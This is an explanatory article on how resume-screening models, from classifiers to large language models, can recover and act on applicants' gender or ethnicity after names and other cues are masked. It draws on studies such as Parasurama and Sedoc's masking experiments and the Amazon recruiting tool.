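# Whether AI hiring models infer protected characteristics that a resume does not state

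## What does it mean for a hiring model to infer something a resume does not state?

Many employers use software called screening models to read resumes and score, rank or shortlist applicants. Discrimination law in many countries covers hiring, and the attributes it protects, such as sex, ethnicity, age, religion and disability, are called protected characteristics. Some employers therefore delete names, pronouns and photographs before the software runs, so that these characteristics cannot affect the result. However, the remaining information is often enough for a person or a model to infer them.

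Suppose an employer removes the name and pronouns from an application for a financial analyst's job in London. The resume still lists a 2022 economics degree from Newnham College, Cambridge, the captaincy of a netball team, four years at an insurance firm, and two languages, English and Tamil. Newnham admits only women as students, so the college alone is enough to infer the applicant's gender. Netball also suggests a woman, but less strongly, since some men play it. Tamil suggests a family from southern India, Sri Lanka or Singapore, though anyone can learn it. The applicant is probably in their mid-twenties, given the graduation date.

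How a hiring model uses a resume depends first on what kind of model it is.

### Three kinds of screening model

Developers train a hiring classifier on past applications, each labeled with its outcome, so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, built one from the records of eight American IT firms. It used the resume text and a few details of the job to predict whether the applicant would get a callback. A model like this learns to reproduce the preferences of those firms' recruiters, whether their reasons were good or bad.

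A matcher compares the resume with the job advert, and a pure matcher does this without using data on who was hired. It turns each document into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding), so that documents about similar things get similar lists. It then estimates fit by computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors, as *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Older applicant tracking systems searched for exact keywords and counted them, according to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025).

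The third kind is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and receives the resume, the job description and an instruction. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 a freelancer's profile and a project brief and asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, with at most two sentences of justification. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues had 18 LLMs either score resumes from 1 to 100 or pick the better of two. An LLM in this role needs no training on the employer's decisions, so its preferences can come from its general training and the prompt.

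Commercial products mix these designs. Eightfold AI's *AI-powered talent matching*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes a matcher that feeds embeddings and cosine similarities into a classifier, which the company trained on tens of millions of past candidate-position pairs with known outcomes. Workday (2026) added an LLM to its HiredScore product in August. The LLM checks each required qualification against the resume, and the results determine a grade from A to D. Customers who don't opt in stay with the older algorithm.

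Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely, probably because they count different things. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27 percent of organisations used AI in recruiting. Resume Genius, a company that sells resume tools, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and team members in 2026; 87 percent reported AI use somewhere in recruitment, and 58 percent reported it in resume screening. One manager pasting resumes into a chatbot may count as AI use in the second survey but not in the first. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, from July 2026, cites an estimate that 90 percent of employers use some form of automated ranking or filtering, which includes simple rule-based systems.

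In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) found that few employers left any selection stage to AI alone, while 62 percent expected to use AI in recruitment in future. *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report on more than 30 employers by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that many were likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. These surveys count uses of AI but do not measure how many employers use a classifier, a matcher or an LLM. The product documents suggest that all three are in use, with LLMs added alongside the older designs.

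### Masking and proxies

Masking, also called anonymisation, redaction or de-identification, means removing or replacing the parts of a resume thought to reveal a protected characteristic. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a paper from Eightfold, states the principle behind it, which is that outcomes are fairest when nobody considers race or sex at any point in the process. Masking comes in degrees. Parasurama and Sedoc first removed names, email addresses and web links, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then every hobby on a list from Wikipedia.

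The remaining text contains many proxies. A proxy is a resume feature that is not itself a protected characteristic but is statistically associated with one. If half the applicants in a pool are women, but eight in ten of those who mention netball are women, netball is a proxy for gender in that pool. In a country where nobody plays netball, it would indicate little, except perhaps that the applicant grew up abroad. A proxy may also be relevant to the job, as speaking Tamil would be if the insurance firm had clients in Chennai.

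Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence of a protected characteristic. Suppose a resume has three features, each twice as common among women as among men and otherwise unrelated to one another. In a balanced pool, the odds that its writer is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, or about 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for any one feature alone. Deleting the obvious giveaways may therefore achieve less than one would hope. They are also hard to replace with neutral entries, because almost any concrete entry carries some association. For this reason, Tan and colleagues, who needed a baseline resume without demographic signals, left out the section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

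### How to read AUROC and F1

Researchers measure how much a text reveals about a protected characteristic by training a classifier, or asking an LLM, to guess it. They report one of two scores, both of which are easy to misread.

AUROC (also AUC) is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose it rates four resumes for how likely the writer is to be a woman. The two women get 0.8 and 0.4, and the two men get 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

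An AUROC of 0.75 does not mean that 75 percent of guesses are right. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier in the example gets only two people out of four. For a large pool the conversion needs assumptions. If the pool is half women and half men, and each group's scores follow a normal curve of the same width with the centres *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) and the best share of correct guesses = Φ(*d*/2),

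where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.75 then corresponds to about 68 percent correct guesses, and 0.82 to about 74 percent. That is well above a coin toss and a long way from knowing.

F1 measures how well a classifier's guesses match applicants' actual groups. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are Malay, and a classifier labels 25 people Malay and is right about 15 of them. Its recall is 0.75 because it found 15 of the 20 Malay applicants, and its precision is 0.6 because 15 of its 25 labels are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.667. For the other 80 applicants, the same guesses give an F1 of 0.903. Macro-F1 is the average of the two groups' F1 scores, here 0.785.

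Averaging F1 across groups matters when one group is large. If 20 people in 100 are Malay, a classifier that labels nobody Malay is right about the other 80, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it scores zero on the Malay group. With four groups of equal size, giving everyone the same label yields a macro-F1 of 0.10 and guessing at random yields about 0.25, so a macro-F1 of 0.5 is well above chance, unlike an AUROC of 0.5.

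### Four claims behind one word

Someone who says a hiring model "infers gender" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The characteristic may be recoverable, meaning that some reader or classifier can predict it from the text better than chance. Recoverability is a property of resumes, whether or not any employer has a screening model. After all three rounds of removal, Parasurama and Sedoc could still predict gender with an AUROC of 0.82. Recoverability varies with the characteristic and the kind of text. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German resumes written by AI, gender was strongly recoverable after masking, but ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

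The characteristic may also be encoded, meaning that one can read it from the model's internal numbers while the model processes the resume. A characteristic can be recoverable from a resume without being encoded. For example, a filter that only counts mentions of "Excel", "SQL" and "forecasting" could not distinguish the Newnham graduate from a man with the same three counts. Real models keep some of the information about the characteristic but not all of it. On the same masked resumes, Parasurama and Sedoc's simple classifier reached 0.75 using word counts and 0.68 using word vectors, the kind of representation a simple matcher uses, so the vectors had lost some of the information in the words.

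A hiring model may use a characteristic it has inferred, meaning that a change in the inferred value changes the score or the decision. Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a characteristic by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the characteristic. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three internal quantities: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It multiplies the first and the last by zero and outputs the middle one. A probe reads *k* perfectly from the last quantity, but changing that quantity would not affect the output.

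The example does not completely separate the two claims, because *k* still affects the output through the sum in the middle. A hiring example can separate them. Suppose a model has one internal number for years of experience and another that is 1 for a women's college and 0 for any other, and its score is ten times the first plus zero times the second. A probe for gender will do well on this model, but replacing Newnham, a women's college, with a mixed college will not change the score.

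Probes have other weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise. A more direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from the model's internal numbers and see whether its behaviour changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did for properties of language. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that the 2020 work concluded that a probe's performance was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

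Last, there may be an outcome disparity, meaning a difference between groups in scores, ranks or shortlisting rates. A model can use gender without producing such a disparity. Suppose the women in a pool earn an average of 74 points for their qualifications and the men 70, with the same spread, and the model correctly identifies every woman and deducts four points from her score. Both groups now average 70, and any cut-off passes the same share of each, so an auditor who compares group averages would miss the deduction.

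Hiring software can also pass ethnic groups at different rates without inferring anything about applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* describe "kill questions", yes-or-no questions at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The software rejects everyone who gives the wrong answer. If 20 percent of one ethnic group's applicants and 5 percent of another's lack that right, the groups' pass rates are 80 and 95 percent.

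A model can use a characteristic only if it encodes it, and it can encode it from the text only if the text reveals it. Disparity can occur even when the text does not reveal the characteristic and the model neither encodes nor uses it. The absence of disparity does not rule out any of the three.

### Association, naming and guessing

A model may use a characteristic such as gender without having an explicit label for it. Amazon's experimental screening tool, which became public in 2018, had learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get the job. Parasurama and Sedoc explain that the tool was not given applicants' gender but worked from the wording of their resumes, and men more often used words such as "executed" and "captured". This kind of classifier assigns weights to words, and those weights happen to sort people by gender. A model that matches resumes to job adverts can produce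 a similar result without any hiring data, because men's resumes may be more similar to an advert written in a masculine style.

An LLM can also name a candidate's group. When Tan and colleagues asked LLMs for the gender and ethnicity of masked, synthetic Singaporean candidates, the models scored an F1 of 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and a macro-F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity. These scores are close to perfect, but the researchers had deliberately added revealing hobbies, languages and activities to the resumes. The results show that the models can name the group when asked, but a prompt for only a score doesn't ask them to.

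The same study found that the LLMs' hiring choices favoured resumes with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Resumes for the same job differed only in the added details, so those details must have affected the choices. But the gap alone does not show whether a model inferred ethnicity and gender from the details and chose on that basis, or just rated a robotics club above a dance class.

A separate case is software designed to guess protected characteristics. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), which reports audits of companies that make or supply hiring tools, found that some tools estimated applicants' gender or ethnicity from the application or just from the name. Some sourcing tools used these estimates to find candidates who would make a workforce more diverse. Candidates often did not know about the estimates, which the ICO judged too inaccurate even for monitoring bias.

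## Why does a model that is never given gender learn to act on it?

If recruiters marked women down in the past, a hiring classifier trained on their scores can predict those scores more accurately by marking women down too. Deleting gender from the data removes the most direct way of doing this, but the classifier can still partly do it by marking down any remaining feature that is more common among women. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a regression omits a relevant variable, the variables correlated with it absorb some of its influence. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) treats "proxying" and omitted-variable bias as two names for the same effect.

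### One proxy

Suppose an employer has scored many past applicants, and each score equals the applicant's skill minus 1 point if she is a woman. Half the applicants are women, and women and men are equally skilled. Each resume fully shows the applicant's skill. Netball appears on 40 percent of women's resumes and 5 percent of men's, and is unrelated to skill. The employer deletes gender from the data and fits a linear regression that predicts the old scores from skill and netball.

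Among 1,000 applicants, 200 women and 25 men list netball, so 89 percent of those who list it are women. Of the 775 who don't, 300 are women, or 39 percent. Every woman lost a point in the old scores, so applicants who list netball lost 0.89 points on average and the rest lost 0.39. At equal skill, applicants who list netball therefore had old scores about 0.50 points lower, and the regression gives netball a weight of about −0.50. If gender had been an input, the regression would have given gender a weight of −1 and netball a weight of zero.

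Deleting gender shrinks the gap between men's and women's average scores from a full point in the old scores to about 0.18 points in the predicted scores. The weight lowers the predicted scores of 40 percent of women and 5 percent of men by 0.50 points, so the gap is 0.35 × 0.50.

But the remaining penalty falls on different people. A woman who doesn't list netball now gets the same prediction as an equally skilled man who doesn't list it. A man who does list it loses half a point relative to other men, though recruiters never deducted it. Ghili and colleagues base their definition of latent discrimination on this kind of distortion. They compare a model with the most accurate one that has gender as an input, and look for changes in how it ranks people of the same gender. In this example, if only one of two equally skilled women lists netball, they get the same prediction when gender is an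 input but different predictions when it isn't.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a similar comparison that an auditor can run on the weights. The auditor fits the model with and without the protected characteristic. If a feature's weight shrinks when the characteristic is included, the feature was standing in for it. Netball's weight goes from −0.50 to zero when gender is included. If the weight on speaking Tamil stayed the same after the auditor added ethnicity, the weight would have some other explanation, such as clients in Chennai.

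### Many proxies

The same reasoning gives a general result. Write the old score as

*y* = *q* − β*w*,

where *q* is skill, *w* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and β is the penalty. Without *w*, the regression does the next best thing and replaces it with *ŵ*, the best linear estimate of *w* from the remaining features. Its prediction is *q* − β*ŵ*, up to the noise in the data. Since skill is equal across genders, the gap between men's and women's average predictions is β times the gap in *ŵ*, and

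gap in *ŵ* = Cov(*ŵ*, *w*) / Var(*w*) = Var(*ŵ*) / Var(*w*) = R².

The middle step works because the error of a least-squares estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate. So the share of the old penalty that remains after the deletion equals R², the share of the variation in gender that the remaining resume features explain. With netball as the only remaining feature, R² is 0.18, which matches the count above.

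If the resumes contain *k* features like netball, each on 40 percent of women's resumes and 5 percent of men's, and the features are independent of one another within each gender, R² is *k* / (*k* + 4.69).

| Number of proxies | Weight on each | Share of the penalty that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.37 | 39% |
| 5 | −0.29 | 52% |
| 10 | −0.19 | 68% |
| 20 | −0.12 | 81% |

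The larger the penalty that remains after gender is deleted, the smaller the weight on each feature. Someone who looks for one suspiciously large weight is therefore less likely to find it when deleting gender has done the least to reduce the penalty.

These figures are for a model that only adds up weights. A more flexible model can also learn that a second or third proxy on the same resume means something different from the first. With five proxies, the best possible predictor of this kind keeps about 59 percent of the penalty rather than 52. This is one reason for the concern, which Parasurama and Sedoc set out to examine, that more sophisticated language models will pick up more information about gender from a resume and use it. Features on real resumes are messier and not independent, so the penalty that survives can only be estimated roughly. Under the normal-curve assumptions used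 earlier to interpret AUROC, Parasurama and Sedoc's score of 0.82 after masking corresponds to an R² of about 0.30, so roughly 30 percent of a penalty would survive.

### When skill and gender are related

When qualifications differ between groups, as they often do, a legitimate qualification also becomes a proxy. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) shows this with ten invented salaries. The true rule pays 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and deducts 500 from immigrants. Immigrants in the data average 4 years of education and natives 6.6. A regression without ethnicity gives 602 plus 128 per year of education. It overstates the value of education because most of the people with little education were immigrants, whose pay the rule reduced.

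The general formula for the error in the weight on a feature *x*, when someone omits a characteristic *s* whose true effect is β, is

β × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*).

Here β is −500 and the error is 28 per year of education, which collecting more data doesn't remove. The surviving penalty still follows the R² rule. An extra 28 per year over a difference of 2.6 years comes to 73, about 15 percent of the 500, and education explains about 15 percent of the variation in ethnicity in these data. But the difference in education would produce a gap of 260 even under a fair rule, and the 73 is added to that, so the total gap no longer measures the penalty.

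The regression can also undervalue a qualification that is more common among women. If women hold more professional certificates than men, and recruiters marked women down, certificate holders will have lower scores than their certificates deserve. The regression will then give certificates too little weight, and women will lose part of the advantage they earned.

The case is harder when the recruiters saw some skill that the resume doesn't show, for example in a work sample. Suppose women are better by 0.4 points on that hidden skill. At equal visible skill, women's old scores then trail men's by only 0.6 points, and the model can attribute only part of that smaller gap to the proxies. If women are better by a full point, the advantage and the penalty cancel, and netball gets no weight even though recruiters docked every woman a point. If men are better on the hidden skill by 0.4 points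 and the recruiters were fair, netball still gets a weight of −0.20. The weight on a proxy reflects whatever difference between the groups the visible qualifications don't explain, so it can't by itself show whether past scores were unfair.

### Two conditions

The surviving penalty is β × R², so it disappears if either factor is zero. It requires both a biased target and remaining features that separate the groups. Žliobaitė draws this conclusion from the formula for regression weights, and Parasurama and Sedoc call both conditions necessary for a biased screening system. Given the case of hidden skill, "biased" here must include any gap in the past scores that the visible qualifications don't account for.

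In *Bias in Multimodal AI*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) varied the two conditions experimentally. They generated 24,000 synthetic applicants and scored each with a weighted sum of qualifications such as education, experience and languages. They chose the weights after consulting a recruitment expert. They then created a second set of scores by subtracting a penalty from women's scores. They trained a small neural network in four ways and compared the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

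With fair scores, the divergence was close to zero, even though the network had gender as an input. With penalised scores and gender as an input, it was 0.452. With penalised scores and only the qualifications, which the designers had generated without regard to gender, it was nearly zero. In the last version, the network had no gender input but did get a numerical summary of the applicant's photograph, and the divergence was 0.171. The summary came from a model trained only to recognise faces, but it contained enough information about gender for the scoring network to recover part of the penalty.

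A scoring network can also learn gender bias from text. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, gave the network short biographies in place of photographs. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the dataset's designers took real biographies from the web and attached them to the synthetic profiles. Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, turned each biography into a vector. Women made up 51 and 52 percent of the top 500 candidates in the two versions when the network learned from fair scores, and 31 and 33 percent when it learned from penalised scores. The shortlists also became less accurate. The BERT version found 78 percent of the truly best 500 candidates after training on fair scores, and 71 percent after training on penalised ones.

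Those biographies still contained pronouns, so the network hardly needed subtle clues. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested masking more closely on the same dataset, using nine ways of turning text into vectors. The researchers trained models on penalised scores and counted how many of the 100 best candidates, judged by the fair scores, appeared in each model's top 100. With the original biographies, the models found 90 to 98 percent of the men in that group and only 35 to 47 percent of the women. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, they found 78 to 86 percent of the men and 61 to 71 percent of the women, a much smaller but still substantial gap. The researchers had also picked model settings partly to keep men's and women's scores close, so a developer who cared only about accuracy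 might well see a larger gap.

All of this evidence comes from synthetic applicants and an artificial penalty. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used real datasets, mostly from outside hiring, but altered the training labels. In the Adult dataset of American incomes, the other columns predict gender with an AUROC of 0.93. This probably explains why *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) found that deleting the gender column from this dataset barely changed accuracy or the disparity between men and women.

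Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some high-income women in the training data as having low incomes. They then measured the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model correctly identified. The gap was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 after they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women, and 0.55 after they relabelled all of them. In a dataset on employment and ethnicity, where the other columns predict ethnicity with an AUROC of only 0.68, full relabelling raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09. Biased labels did less harm as the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one.

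They also tested a popular rival explanation, that models discriminate because the training data contain too few women. Removing 80 percent of the women from the Adult training data raised the difference only from 0.08 to 0.09, though removing all of them raised it to 0.21. This is roughly what the derivation implies. If the scores are fair, netball players have the same average score as others with the same skill, however few of them are women, so once skill is known, playing netball does not help predict the score.

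### No concept of gender required

The netball regression has an intercept and two weights. None of them represents gender, and no step in the fitting identifies which applicants are women. Least squares finds the values that reproduce the old scores with the smallest error. However, the intercept and the netball term in each prediction add up to minus one times the best available estimate of whether the applicant is a woman. The predictions are therefore identical to those of a program that first estimates each applicant's gender and then deducts points in proportion. The absence of an explicit step that identifies women does not show that the regression is harmless.

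A larger network may form something closer to a concept of gender if that helps it predict the target. Peña and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of their BERT-based network on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors near each other. After training on fair scores, the applicants clustered by professional sector. After training on penalised scores, those clusters broke up and most applicants fell into two regions, one for each gender, even though the researchers had not trained the network to classify gender. Such maps distort distances, so this one is suggestive evidence of what the network encodes. The change in the shortlists is the evidence that the network used gender.

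The problem comes from omitting gender during training, so one remedy is to include it then and neutralise it afterwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and later work by Žliobaitė and by Ghili and colleagues proposed it too.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known real case is the hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Almost everything public about it comes from a Reuters report, Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

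According to these people, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. Each model learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to skills common to most IT applicants, such as the ability to code in particular languages. One person said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes.

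The low weight on common skills fits the derivation. A skill that nearly everyone lists can't explain why one past applicant did better than another, so the model gives more weight to words that vary between resumes. If both the use of "executed" and the target correlate with gender, the word acts as a proxy for gender, as "netball" does, but with a smaller weight of the opposite sign.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still find other ways of sorting candidates that might prove discriminatory. The table above illustrates the difficulty. If a developer finds two of five proxies, deletes them and retrains, the surviving share of the penalty falls from 52 to 39 percent. The weight on each remaining proxy grows in size from −0.29 to −0.37, which partly makes up for the deleted ones. With ten proxies, deleting two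 lowers the share only from 68 to 63 percent.

According to the sources, Amazon's executives lost hope in the project because the tool often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random, and not only because of the bias, which people often give as the reason. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. A tool can be useless at finding good engineers and still be reliably biased against women.

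It is unclear how much the tool affected anyone. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems and said only that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

The report also leaves out what the models were learning to predict, and the public record does not settle it. Parasurama and Sedoc's account implies that the target was who got hired. Dastin says only that the models learned from patterns in resumes submitted over ten years, most of them from men. If the target was who got hired, a majority of male applicants would not by itself teach the models to prefer men, and one would have to suspect the hiring decisions or some difference that the resumes didn't show. If the target was something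 like resemblance to the typical past candidate, the male majority itself biased the target, and even fair recruiters could not have prevented it.

### Associations from general text

Using no hiring data prevents a model from learning gender bias in the way described so far, but a language model still has associations from the text its developers trained it on. Parasurama and Sedoc cite the standard example, word vectors that place "computer programmer" near "man" and "homemaker" near "woman". Peña and colleagues review further work, including vectors trained on a hundred years of text, whose associations tracked historical stereotypes about who did which job. The vectors reflect which words appear near each other in text that nobody labelled with hiring decisions.

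A matcher can pass such associations into its scores. Suppose its vectors have only two numbers, one for technical content and one for how closely the wording resembles text about men. An engineering job advert has the vector (3, 1). Two applicants have the same technical content, but one writes in a more masculine style and gets (3, 1), while the other gets (3, −1). Their cosine similarities with the advert are 1 and 0.8. The second applicant ranks lower even though no recruiter penalised anyone and the matcher was not trained on hiring decisions.

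An LLM that scores resumes from a prompt can reach the same result in more ways. It produces a score as a likely continuation of the text before it, and what is likely depends on its training. It may have learned to associate netball with women, and to associate women less with the words typically used to describe engineers. Or netball may appear less often than robotics in writing about good engineers, which could lower the score without any association with gender and still disadvantage women. Either explanation could account for the preferences that Tan and colleagues found, since their LLMs had no employer's past decisions to learn from. However, the experiment doesn't trace those preferences to particular texts, and the later training that developers use to shape an LLM's answers may also have contributed.

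The R² rule can't estimate the effect of this route, because there is no fixed penalty for the proxies to absorb part of. The effect can even change direction with the job, since an association that hurts women applying to be engineers may help them when they apply to be nurses. It doesn't depend on the employer's own hiring record, so it can occur even at a firm that has always hired fairly.

Training on fair scores may reduce the effect of stereotypes that a language model has already learned. BERT and RoBERTa learned from large amounts of general text, and Peña and colleagues left both unchanged while they trained a scoring network on top. When the target was fair scores, that network still produced balanced shortlists, because any stereotypes in the vectors did not help it predict the scores. An LLM that scores resumes straight from a prompt has no such layer between its associations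 and the result. In products that feed general-purpose embeddings into a classifier, the quality of the past decisions used for training determines whether the classifier weakens or strengthens the inherited associations.

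## How much gender information stays in real resumes as more is removed?

How much of an old penalty survives masking depends on how well the remaining text separates men from women. Measuring that requires real applications. The most thorough attempt, by Parasurama and Sedoc, used 709,000 resumes from eight IT firms, obtained through an HR analytics company. The records also included each applicant's self-reported gender, experience and education, and the job they wanted.

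### Comparing like with like

A classifier can do well on such data without detecting any difference in how men and women present themselves. Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for a design job, and 20 women and 80 men apply for a hardware job. A classifier that only identifies which job a resume is for, and rates every design applicant as more likely to be a woman, has an AUROC of 0.80 across the two jobs but 0.5 within either one. A screening model ranks people who want the same job, so the AUROC within a job matters more to an employer.

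Parasurama and Sedoc guarded against this in two ways. First, they paired each man's resume with a woman's that had the same level of degree, the same broad field of study, experience within two years of his, and similar skills. To compare skills, they averaged the word vectors of the skills, job titles and other work-related keywords in each resume, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the two averages. The pairing left 348,000 resumes, half of them from women. Second, they calculated the AUROC separately within each job posting and averaged the results, giving more weight to postings with more applicants.

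These precautions lowered the score only slightly. With nothing removed, a simple classifier scored 0.88 on the unmatched resumes and 0.85 on the matched ones. Within single postings, it scored 0.84 and 0.83 respectively. Differences between kinds of IT job therefore explain only a small part of what the classifier learned, although matched applicants may still differ in their specialisms.

### Names, gendered words and hobbies

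The simple classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, which ignores word order. The counts were weighted so that words found in few resumes count for more (TF-IDF). The last column below converts each AUROC into the highest possible share of correct guesses, using the earlier normal-curve formula and assuming equal numbers of men and women.

| Removed from the resume | Classifier | AUROC | Within one posting | Correct guesses |
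|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmatched) | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 | 80% |
| Nothing (matched) | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 | 77% |
| Names and IDs | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Also gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 | 68% |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 | 68% |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 | 74% |

Deleting names, emails and links had the largest effect. Deleting the 29 gendered words on the researchers' list took off another 0.03. Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, even though people often cite them as an obvious sign of gender.

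Parasurama and Sedoc then kept the same text but replaced the classifier with BigBird, a transformer for long documents. A transformer is a neural network that interprets each word in the context of the others, so it can pick up phrasing and style as well as vocabulary. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82, as much as it had fallen when they deleted the names. The amount of gender information that can be recovered from a masked resume therefore depends on the model used. BigBird dates from 2020, and a current language model trained on the same resumes might well recover more.

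### The words that gave gender away

The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how far each word moved the prediction on each resume, to find out what BigBird relied on. The list of terms most predictive of women starts with "hopper" and "grace", presumably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. It also includes "ballet", "Wellesley" (a women's college in Massachusetts), "receptionist", "Pinterest" and "skincare". The men's list starts with "eagle" and includes "scout", "forklift", "fantasy", "sergeant" and "cars".

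Several of these terms remained because the earlier removals were incomplete. The list of gendered words included "he", "him" and "her" but not "his", "brother", "mom", "lady" or "actress", and all five were among the top 20 predictors for one gender or the other. Deleting "fraternity" and "sorority" left the Greek letters in the organizations' names, so "psi", "chi" and "tau" predicted men and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta" predicted women. The Wikipedia list of hobbies evidently missed "ballet".

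When the researchers deleted the 100 most predictive terms, which must have included nearly all of these, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, so a more careful list would probably not have lowered it much. "Wellesley" probably reveals the applicant's gender on the few resumes that contain it, but it doesn't help predict gender on the rest.

Some of the other words fit stereotypes about how men and women write. "Diligently" and "carefully" predicted women, while "aggressively" and "technically" predicted men. Others don't fit, such as "collectively", which predicted men, and "independently", which predicted women. It is unclear why "lgbt" predicted men or "padding" predicted women, though "padding" may come from web design, where it is a layout setting.

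The word "married" on a resume suggested that the applicant was a man. In an interview, Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes* (2024), Parasurama explained that employers tend to see husbands and fathers as responsible and mothers as less reliable, so men have more reason to mention their families. He also reported that women were much less likely to put their address on a resume. A missing address is hard to mask by deleting words. Deleting everyone's address would remove the cue, but whoever masks the resumes would first have to know to look for it.

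Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, compared how well the words predict gender with how masculine or feminine they are in word vectors, and found a low correlation. "Forklift" and "Pinterest" may help a classifier even though they aren't gendered words like "waitress". A list of gendered words drawn up from intuition will miss most of what a classifier can use.

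### Removing up to 40,000 terms

Parasurama and Sedoc went on deleting the most predictive terms, in order of their SHAP values, until little was left.

| Most predictive terms removed | AUROC | Within one posting | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 66% |
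| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 53% |

The first ten thousand deletions lowered the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.72, and the next ten thousand lowered it by almost as much again. The gender information is therefore spread thinly over a very large vocabulary, as in the earlier example with many weak proxies. If a few dozen strong clues had carried most of it, the early deletions would have caused most of the decline.

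To see how the deletions affected callback predictions, the researchers ran their callback model, a second BigBird, on the same thinned-out test resumes. It performed as well as before until the gender classifier's AUROC had fallen to about 0.7, somewhere after the ten-thousandth deletion. Its performance then dropped too, and it was useless by the time gender was almost impossible to guess.

The first part of this result is encouraging because thousands of terms helped reveal gender but did not help predict a callback, so an employer would lose nothing by deleting them. Under the same normal-curve assumptions as before, a drop from 0.82 to 0.70 would cut the surviving share of a penalty from about 30 percent to about 12 percent.

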